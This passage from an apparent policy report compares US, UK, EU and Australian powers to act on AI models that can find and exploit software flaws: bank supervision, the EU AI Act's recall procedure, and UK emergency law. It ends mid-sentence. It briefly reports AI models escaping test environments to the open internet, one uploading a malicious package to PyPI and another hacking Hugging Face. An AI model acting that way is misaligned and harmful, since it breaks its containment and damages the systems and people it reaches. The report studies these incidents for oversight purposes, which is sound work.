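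The NSA's role may also worry companies, because the agency uses secret flaws for spying. Under a policy published in 2017, officials from several agencies decide which flaws the government will disclose and which it will keep secret. Neither the order nor the launch announcement rules out keeping a flaw secret after a company reports it. The government would lose little by publicly promising to pass every reported flaw to the maker of the affected product, and the promise might bring in more reports.

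Gold Eagle could still be useful if it concentrates on a few serious flaws. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell makers what to fix first and operators what to do when they cannot install a patch. Gold Eagle's success at this is hard to judge because officials do not seem to have published figures on how many flaws it has helped to fix.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

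In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does most of this work. It takes reports of flaws, publishes warnings and helps with serious incidents. Its free Early Warning service tells registered organisations about signs of attack or weak points in their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, so it can learn what foreign attackers are doing without negotiating with another department. British companies may worry that GCHQ will keep flaws secret, as American companies worry that the NSA will.

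The EU spreads the work across its member states. Each country has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, and names one to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. The teams share technical information through the CSIRTs network. A separate network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. It helps them agree on what is happening in a large incident and prepares decisions for political leaders.

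| Body | Part in repairing systems | Whom it can order to install a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Coordinates disclosure, lists exploited flaws and publishes warnings | Civilian federal agencies |
| Gold Eagle | Sorts and prioritises AI-discovered flaws | Nobody |
| NCSC | Takes reports, warns organisations and helps with serious incidents | Nobody |
| CSIRTs network | Shares technical details between national teams | Nobody |
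| EU-CyCLONe | Coordinates national officials in a large crisis | Nobody |

The EU requires more reporting from software makers than the United States does. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital parts sold in the EU to report any flaw in them that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The rule covers American companies that sell in the EU, so European officials may now hear of an exploited flaw in American software before CISA does.

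Makers do not have to report a flaw until somebody has exploited it, so the reporting duty starts too late to help with most flaws that models find. Even if the duty had been in force in April, makers would not have had to report any of the unexploited flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Volunteer projects such as FFmpeg are also largely exempt, although companies that sell products containing FFmpeg are not.

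The late trigger makes sense because if makers had to report every unrepaired flaw, governments would collect details of thousands of them. That collection would be the same kind of target for attackers as VINCE. The Act also lets a national CSIRT delay sharing the details of an exploited flaw when doing so would be dangerous.

### The law that protects companies sharing information

American companies share most threat information voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits over sharing information about threats or defences if they follow its rules. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists further protections against antitrust claims, loss of confidentiality and action by regulators. The law counts a security vulnerability as threat information, so a report about a flaw fits the definition, but a test score showing that a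 model is good at hacking probably does not.

The law is in force as of early December 2026 but expires on 11 December. Congress last extended it in September, through the stopgap that also keeps the Defense Production Act in force. The law has already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The first lapse lasted about six weeks, during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

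Industry groups, including banks and utilities, want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 and hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

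Gold Eagle depends on this law more than most programmes do. A senior White House official told reporters in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official was pressing Congress to act and had reason to make the danger sound serious. A lapse would not make sharing illegal, and information that companies had already shared under the law would stay protected. Wiley Rein suggests contracts between Gold Eagle and its participants could replace some of the protection.

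But contracts take time to negotiate, and a contract with the government cannot stop a customer from suing. During a lapse, a company that found attackers using a new flaw on a Friday night might wait for its lawyers before telling CISA or its competitors, and even a delay of two or three days would matter a great deal. Officials and industry groups have warned of this effect, but there seems to be no published measure of how much sharing fell during the two earlier lapses.

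CISA could still order federal agencies to install a patch, because that power comes from a different law, but its voluntary work with everyone else would become slower. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) notes that the legal authority for the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which helps CISA detect intrusions on federal networks, expires on the same day. If Congress misses the date, CISA could have a harder time getting companies' reports of attacks and detecting attacks on the government's own systems.

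## Financial and other sector regulators

CISA cannot order a bank or a water company to install a patch, but their own regulators sometimes can. Bank supervisors have the strongest powers of this kind, and finance officials were among the first to act publicly on Mythos Preview.

### The meeting of 7 April

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend.

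The officials wanted to make sure the banks understood the danger and were defending their systems. They also reportedly urged the banks to use Mythos itself to look for flaws in those systems (Banking Exchange, *US Officials Sound Alarm Over Advanced AI Cyber Risks*). Banks needed Anthropic's permission to use the model. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it by 10 April. At the time, the Pentagon was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

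Finance officials could move this fast partly because many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for an industry meeting. The sector is also unusually easy to reach, because a few banks matter to the whole financial system and the Treasury is the lead agency for the sector's security. Nobody could do the same for drinking water, because about 50,000 separate community systems supply it.

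White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision. Hassett may have been describing an informal understanding, since there is no known order to the company.

### Repairs and paused examinations

Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that by mid-May Mythos was finding between several hundred and thousands of low- or moderate-risk flaws for banks to repair. The model was very good at combining such flaws into a serious attack, so banks could not safely leave them for later. They fixed within days some flaws that might previously have waited weeks. The risk of combined flaws is a problem for any system that ranks flaws one at a time, as CISA's June directive does.

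*Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 May that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks, giving the banks more time. The OCC was itself trying out Mythos. A short pause makes sense because the specialists who answer examiners' questions often also have to organise the repairs.

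A more worrying, longer-term change began before Mythos appeared, when the OCC started reviewing its confidential warnings to banks to focus them on material financial risk, according to Bloomberg's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). A security weakness may cost a bank nothing until somebody breaks in, so examiners could drop warnings that matter. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits for this reason.

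### The legal powers behind the invitation

Bessent and Powell are not known to have ordered anything at the meeting, and Bessent could not have ordered a bank to fix its computers. The OCC is part of the Treasury, but the law bars the secretary from intervening in its enforcement cases. The influence came from the executives' knowledge that the Federal Reserve and the OCC supervise their banks and can punish them. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) describes the main powers:

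- **Examination.** The OCC examines every bank fully at least once every 12 to 18 months, including its cybersecurity, and can return whenever it likes.
- **Orders.** If a bank runs its systems in an unsafe or unsound way, the OCC can issue a public cease-and-desist order or a fine. This normally takes months. In urgent cases federal law also allows a temporary order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.
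- **Incident notification.** A bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident.
- **Supplier oversight.** Under the Bank Service Company Act, regulators can examine services that outside companies perform for banks. They choose suppliers by how critical the service is and by how many banks and assets depend on it.

The OCC had about 2,070 examiners for roughly 1,000 institutions in September 2025, far more supervision than any other sector in this comparison gets. It could probably use a temporary order to make a bank disconnect a dangerously exposed system the same day, but it would have to show that the bank's practice was likely to cause serious financial harm before an ordinary case could finish.

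These powers bind banks and some of their suppliers, but do not directly bind a model's developer. A bank regulator can't tell Anthropic to withdraw a model because criminals might attack banks with it. A test showing that a model can break into banks also doesn't trigger the notification rule, because it is not an incident at any bank.

Financial regulators come closest to overseeing AI developers through their oversight of banks' suppliers. If hundreds of banks relied on one developer's model to process payments, regulators could examine that service, including how the developer protects the banks' data and what happens if the service fails. The examination would not cover what the developer sells to other customers. In the autumn, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining advanced AI in banking, but it covers how banks use the technology.

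Regulators also have to protect what they learn. A bank's list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and in 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' emails. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (July 2026) announced that examiners could review the most sensitive material at the bank instead of copying it to government systems. The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of confidential supervisory information. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce this promise, although the banks' own 36-hour notification deadline is a binding rule.

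### London, Frankfurt and Singapore

Supervisors elsewhere mostly used the powers they already had over banks.

| Authority | Response in 2026 | When a bank must report a serious cyber incident |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Meeting on 7 April; some examinations paused by 20 May | Within 36 hours of determining that it qualifies |
| Bank of England | Joint statement on 15 May | Immediately, with no set number of hours |
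| European Central Bank (ECB) | Meeting in the week of 25 May; letter on 7 July | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Singapore | Advisory from the national cyber agency by early July | Within 1 hour of discovery, to the Monetary Authority of Singapore |

The Bank of England issued its statement with the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The FCA text tells firms to prepare to fix more flaws, and to fix them faster, including flaws in suppliers' software. A footnote says the text is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2026) nevertheless describes the text as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules.

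The ECB acted later but asked for something more concrete. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, gave the chief executives of the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to submit action plans with named responsibilities and timetables. Her letter relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, and holds banks fully accountable for risks from services they outsource. The letter also postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027. AFME, the European banks' trade association, had asked the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and delay some inspections so that technical staff could work on repairs.

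Both authorities had trouble getting their banks the tool that American banks were using. Anthropic said on 16 April that UK institutions would have Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said at the end of May that UK banks had still not worked out access. Eurozone banks were still excluded in July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). DORA lets a supervisor demand better defences, but it doesn't give banks or supervisors a right to use a particular model.

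Singapore has the fastest reporting rule of the four. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can also restrict a bank that doesn't fix its systems. In 2023, after repeated outages at DBS, the country's largest bank, the regulator barred it from making non-essential IT changes for six months. But the frontier-AI advisory that the ECB recommends to its own banks came from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, which does not supervise banks.

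By October, regulators' concern had shifted towards recovery after an attack. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and whether they could control their AI agents. That month, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

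### Whether an AI developer could be a critical supplier

The EU and the UK have gone further than the United States in regulating technology companies that many financial firms depend on. Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical. They consider how badly its failure would affect the financial system, which firms rely on it, whether those firms use it for important functions, and how easily they could replace it. One of the authorities then oversees the supplier and can inspect it, demand information and recommend changes.

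If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier simply for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the service.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then make rules for the supplier and give it binding directions, which is a stronger power than the EU's. The regime began in January 2025, and a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. It urged the Treasury to designate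 major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

An AI developer could qualify under either regime, because a hosted model is a digital service and neither law excludes AI. The EU's first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all host Anthropic's models. None of the 19 was a company whose main business is developing AI, and neither the EU nor the UK appears to have designated one since.

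Designation would still be a poor way to deal with a dangerous model, because the legal tests concern banks' dependence on a supplier. Mythos was dangerous to European banks in April even though they could not use it, so its developer would probably have met neither test then. Designation also takes months.

These rules fit the June shutdown of Fable 5 much better. If banks had come to rely on that model for an important service, its sudden loss would have been the kind of disruption the rules are meant to prevent. A supervisor could not have overruled the US government, but it could have required the developer to plan for such a disruption and the banks to keep a substitute ready.

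### Electricity, water, health and telecommunications

Other US regulators have less direct power over security, and most of their rules work slowly.

| Sector | Main US regulator | Power to order security measures | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Binding standards for the high-voltage grid; the energy secretary can give emergency orders | Years for a new standard; up to 70 days to act on a patch; same day in a declared emergency |
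| Water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Risk assessments and emergency plans; emergency orders if an attack threatens | Five-year cycle for assessments; days for an emergency order |
| Health | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Rules on protecting patient records; its drug and device agency covers medical devices | Up to 60 days to report a large breach; often years for an enforcement case |
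| Telecommunications | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Few general security duties; can block new authorisations for risky foreign equipment | Two hours for carriers to report many major outages; months or years for a new rule |

Electricity has the best rules outside finance. FERC approves mandatory security standards and can fine companies more than $1 million a day for breaking them. Grid operators have 35 days to assess a new patch for their more important systems, and another 35 to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk. These deadlines are very long compared with the minutes it can take to write an exploit.

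The emergency power is much faster. The president can declare a grid security emergency over an imminent cyberattack, and the energy secretary can then order protective measures without notice, for up to 15 days at a time. A model's test score alone would probably not qualify as such an emergency. FERC's standards also don't cover most of the local networks that deliver power to homes.

HHS mainly protects patient data. It requires hospitals to assess risks and take reasonable precautions, and it usually investigates after a breach. A hospital can therefore have a serious flaw in its scheduling or heating system without any federal health regulator telling it to install a patch. Device makers face tighter rules, because the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a new networked device that lacks a plan for fixing flaws.

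The FCC gave up much of the power it had claimed in 2025. In January, after Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies, it ruled that a wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. A new majority withdrew the ruling in November and relied on the carriers' voluntary commitments instead.

Telecommunications may now have the lightest general security duties of the four sectors, but I think water is weaker in practice, because large carriers have security teams while most water systems are small public bodies or companies with few technical staff. Federal law requires risk assessments only from water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and most serve fewer. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements on assessments and emergency plans. Some still used default passwords. That year the EPA's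 inspector general found critical or high-risk flaws at 97 drinking-water systems serving about 27 million people.

In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two industry groups sued, a court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October. The EPA can still issue an emergency order if state and local authorities have not acted on a threatened attack that could endanger drinking water, but a small town may have no one who knows how to carry out the order.

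### Early access for smaller organisations

Glasswing's launch partners included one bank and no hospital or utility. On 1 May, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos. Reuters reported that large banks shared some of their findings with smaller ones. Sharing helps when both banks use the same software, but it can't reveal a flaw in a small bank's own setup.

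Reuters also reported that cost was a barrier. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, though it gave some users credits. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt at its simulated networks would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Even a small bank could afford that occasionally. Finding people to run the model and fix the flaws it finds is probably harder. CrowdStrike, a specialist security company, spent a weekend working out how to use Mythos before starting to look for flaws.

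Smaller organisations may gain more when their suppliers get access. About 70% of the banks the OCC supervises have less than $1 billion in assets, and community banks often depend on outside companies for their technology. Kutler and Weldon report that Broadridge, which provides technology to many financial firms, joined Glasswing in June. One supplier's repair can protect hundreds of customers. Bank regulators can examine whether important suppliers are making such repairs.

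Hospitals and utilities also benefit when Glasswing partners fix widely used operating systems and browsers. But they rely on specialised equipment as well, such as scanners and pump controllers, whose makers were not among the launch partners. Executive Order 14409 told CISA to help small operators get defensive tools, but the government does not appear to have published how many of those operators have received access to restricted models.

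## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Most of the best models come from American or Chinese companies, so other governments usually have to deal with dangerous models built abroad. A government can regulate what a foreign company sells in its territory and protect the computers there, but it can't stop a person in a third country from using the model to attack those computers. The EU has the clearest power over sales, the UK has the most testing experience, and Australia can intervene directly in systems under attack.

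### From classification to recall under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, act directly against the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The strongest powers cover models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

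According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it. The Commission may therefore hear of a model during training, although the notice concerns computing power, not hacking skill. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable. The provider must wait six months after designation before asking for a reassessment.

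A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert does not itself restrict the model, and the Commission can act without one.

The next two steps gather evidence. Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and other information from the provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

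The Commission's July procedural rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), make this right of access very broad. It can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company does not learn what the testers tried. American and British testers get access to unreleased models only by agreement.

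The last step is Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a provider to do three things:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The wording is odd in two ways. The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission would normally have to evaluate a model before using Article 93 to enforce that duty. The third item requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this lets the Commission withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to demand better safeguards. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

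Article 93 is also worded as a request. The Commission cannot turn off a model itself, but under Article 101 it can fine a provider that refuses the request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for every breach, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access.

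### How quickly the Commission could act

The powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The EU amended the AI Act over the summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI, on which the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, but did not postpone these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

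The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. In its guidance on the August date, the European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if they are not sufficient. If a provider offers good commitments during the discussions, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The formal route would probably take months. The provider needs time to answer questions, and testers need time with the model. Before a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, providers also have procedural rights from EU product-safety law. These normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority imposes a measure, unless the matter is urgent.

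Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of getting its powers under that law, but the first fine came two years later, in December 2025.

The July rules let the Commission act much faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The rules set no minimum notice period. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules took effect on 10 August.

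There is no public sign that the Commission has used this option against an AI developer, but it has threatened a similar measure under the Digital Services Act. On 22 April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme that paid users to watch videos, and two days later TikTok suspended the scheme voluntarily. The threat of an interim order could work as quickly on an AI developer that wants to keep its European customers.

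A developer that challenged an interim order would have a reasonable legal argument. The Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim orders. The Commission created the power to issue them in a procedural regulation that was supposed to fill in the details of those articles, and a court might decide that this exceeded the Commission's authority. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out the procedure for doing so quickly.

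If the Commission had held these powers in June, it would also have had to show a probable infringement, such as a failure by Anthropic to assess or reduce Fable 5's risks. A single reported bypass would have been weak evidence of such a failure, because the company had tested the safeguards before release with help from two governments. The Commission's case would be much stronger against a developer that released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards.

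Companies can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page confirms. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, but a judge can suspend it while the case continues. This gives companies considerably more protection than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department in June.

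### Which models the Act covers

The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They therefore do not cover a model that nobody offers in the EU. A developer could avoid an order by blocking European customers, but criminals elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon.

A withdrawal order has limited value even when the Act applies. Removing a hosted model from the EU market blocks European attackers who don't disguise their location, but it also blocks European defenders. The order would reduce the danger mainly if the developer responded by fixing the model for everyone, which it might do to avoid running a separate European version.

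Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to classify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

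If an American developer has an unreleased model that only its researchers in California use, the European Commission probably has no power over it. If the developer also lets its Paris office use the model for routine business, the Commission has a stronger case, because that no longer looks like research. This is a serious gap because developers have their most capable models before anyone else does.

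The Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but it applies in full to those with systemic risk. A non-European laboratory must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers such a model there. The Commission could therefore order Z.ai to take down the official download of a model like GLM-5.3, and fine it for refusing. Collecting the fine from a company with few European assets would be difficult, and people could keep using the copies they already had. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission could not use it to stop users from passing copies on.

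The interim power is more useful before the weights come out. If a laboratory announces a release date, as Moonshot did eleven days ahead with Kimi K3, the Commission could in theory use that time to forbid release in the EU. It would have to find a probable infringement very quickly. A laboratory in Beijing might also ignore the order, or publish the weights elsewhere with a licence that excludes Europeans.

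### How the EU got access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act. It might not have had jurisdiction anyway, because Anthropic was offering the model only to selected partners, which made it less clear that Anthropic had placed it on the EU market. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reports that no European organisation outside the UK had early access.

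European officials therefore had to ask for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, in a letter that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, should have it. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

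Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency would join Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on security, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* says the EU first needed a mechanism with suitable safeguards. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* also reports a question about how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model.

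Two weeks after the offer, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access without a licence. The Commission responded that American controls on the company "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026), but it had no power to do more. In July, Anthropic was still working with Washington on access for foreign partners, so the order probably explains part of the delay.

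ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

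There is only weak evidence for The Next Web's view that this is an early example of the AI Act at work. The offer came two months before the Commission could use its Article 92 power to demand access, and the Commission credited its "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. The start of enforcement in August may still have encouraged the company to finish the talks.

### The first enforcement test

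The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's break-ins. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code.

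Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

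By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. If they do, the Commission will have taken four or five months from the start of its powers to open a case over incidents that the companies themselves had disclosed. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, which is very small for a job that includes testing frontier models.

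The main legal dispute is over the research exemption. Lawyers told reporters that it covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents might still show that the companies had failed to assess risks properly.

The exemption covers models only before they reach the EU market. The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face looks exempt, since OpenAI had not released it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been in limited release since 26 June, so the exemption had probably stopped applying to it if any of its early customers were in the EU.

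OpenAI could also point out that the Commission had no power to fine anyone when the breach happened in July. The Commission would then have to show that the failure continued after 2 August, for example because the company kept running similar tests with the same weak controls. The Commission would avoid that problem if it instead demanded better controls for the future.

### The United Kingdom

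The UK tested Mythos Preview in April, months before ENISA got access. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a long record of working with developers, and its assessment of Kimi K3 showed that it can work fast. But AISI cannot demand access to a model, and no UK regulator has a general power to restrict one.

Some people think AISI gets good access because it isn't a regulator, since a company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine it. The comparison with ENISA fits this view, although the UK's close intelligence ties with the United States may matter as much. But the least careful developer is the most likely to refuse access.

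The broadest emergency law is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary regulations on almost any subject if an emergency has happened or is about to happen. An emergency can be a threat of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to supplies of money, water or energy, to communications or to health services. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow.

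Ministers could use these powers within a day. The regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. Courts can also strike down the regulations.

A test score alone would probably not meet the standard, because ministers would need evidence that an attack was close. The regulations would also apply only in the UK. They could make internet providers block a model or make a British data centre stop running it, but an attacker in another country could keep using it. No government is known to have used Part 2, even during the Covid pandemic.

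The UK's NIS Regulations 2018 set network security rules for operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, and for some digital companies, including cloud providers. Regulators can order these organisations to improve their security and fine them up to £17 million. An AI developer might count as a cloud provider because customers use its model over the internet, but its duty would still be to secure its own service, not to stop customers from using it to attack others.

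The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs began debating in January 2026, would, as introduced, extend these rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. It would also let a minister give directions to a regulated organisation when a threat to its systems endangers national security.

That last power is the most relevant because it can be used in response to a threat, before any break-in. A minister could use it to make power companies disconnect systems that a new model can easily attack. It would apply to an AI developer only if the developer was itself a regulated organisation. Whether a company counts as a critical supplier depends on how much others rely on it, as in the financial rules on suppliers.

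A reckless release might be a crime under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that somebody is likely to use it for hacking. Model weights are data, so a prosecutor could try to use the section against a developer that published them after its own tests showed the model could help with hacking. But security researchers routinely share hacking tools, and prosecutors have been careful not to treat that as a crime. A prosecution would also come after the release, and the people responsible would have to be within reach of a British court.

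Britain could also use export controls and the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to stop a foreign buyer from getting the weights of a model developed in London, but these laws do not affect a model that is already in California.

The government has planned to fill this gap since at least July 2024, when it promised in the King's Speech to look for suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers later said they would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding, but they had not published a bill by early 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed his own bill to create an AI regulator, but bills from individual peers rarely become law without government support.

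A law giving AISI the right to test models on sale in the UK would be useful and fairly easy to write. A power to withdraw them from sale would be less useful, for the same reason as in the EU. British officials facing a dangerous American model would mostly have to persuade the developer or the US government to act, while the NCSC warned British organisations.

### Australia

Australia has the strongest powers over the systems a model might attack. Under Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can authorise officials to intervene when a cyber incident has affected, is affecting or is about to affect a critical asset. The Act covers eleven sectors, including energy, water, health care, banking, communications and data storage.

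The incident must seriously threaten Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security, and no other law may offer a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three kinds of measure:

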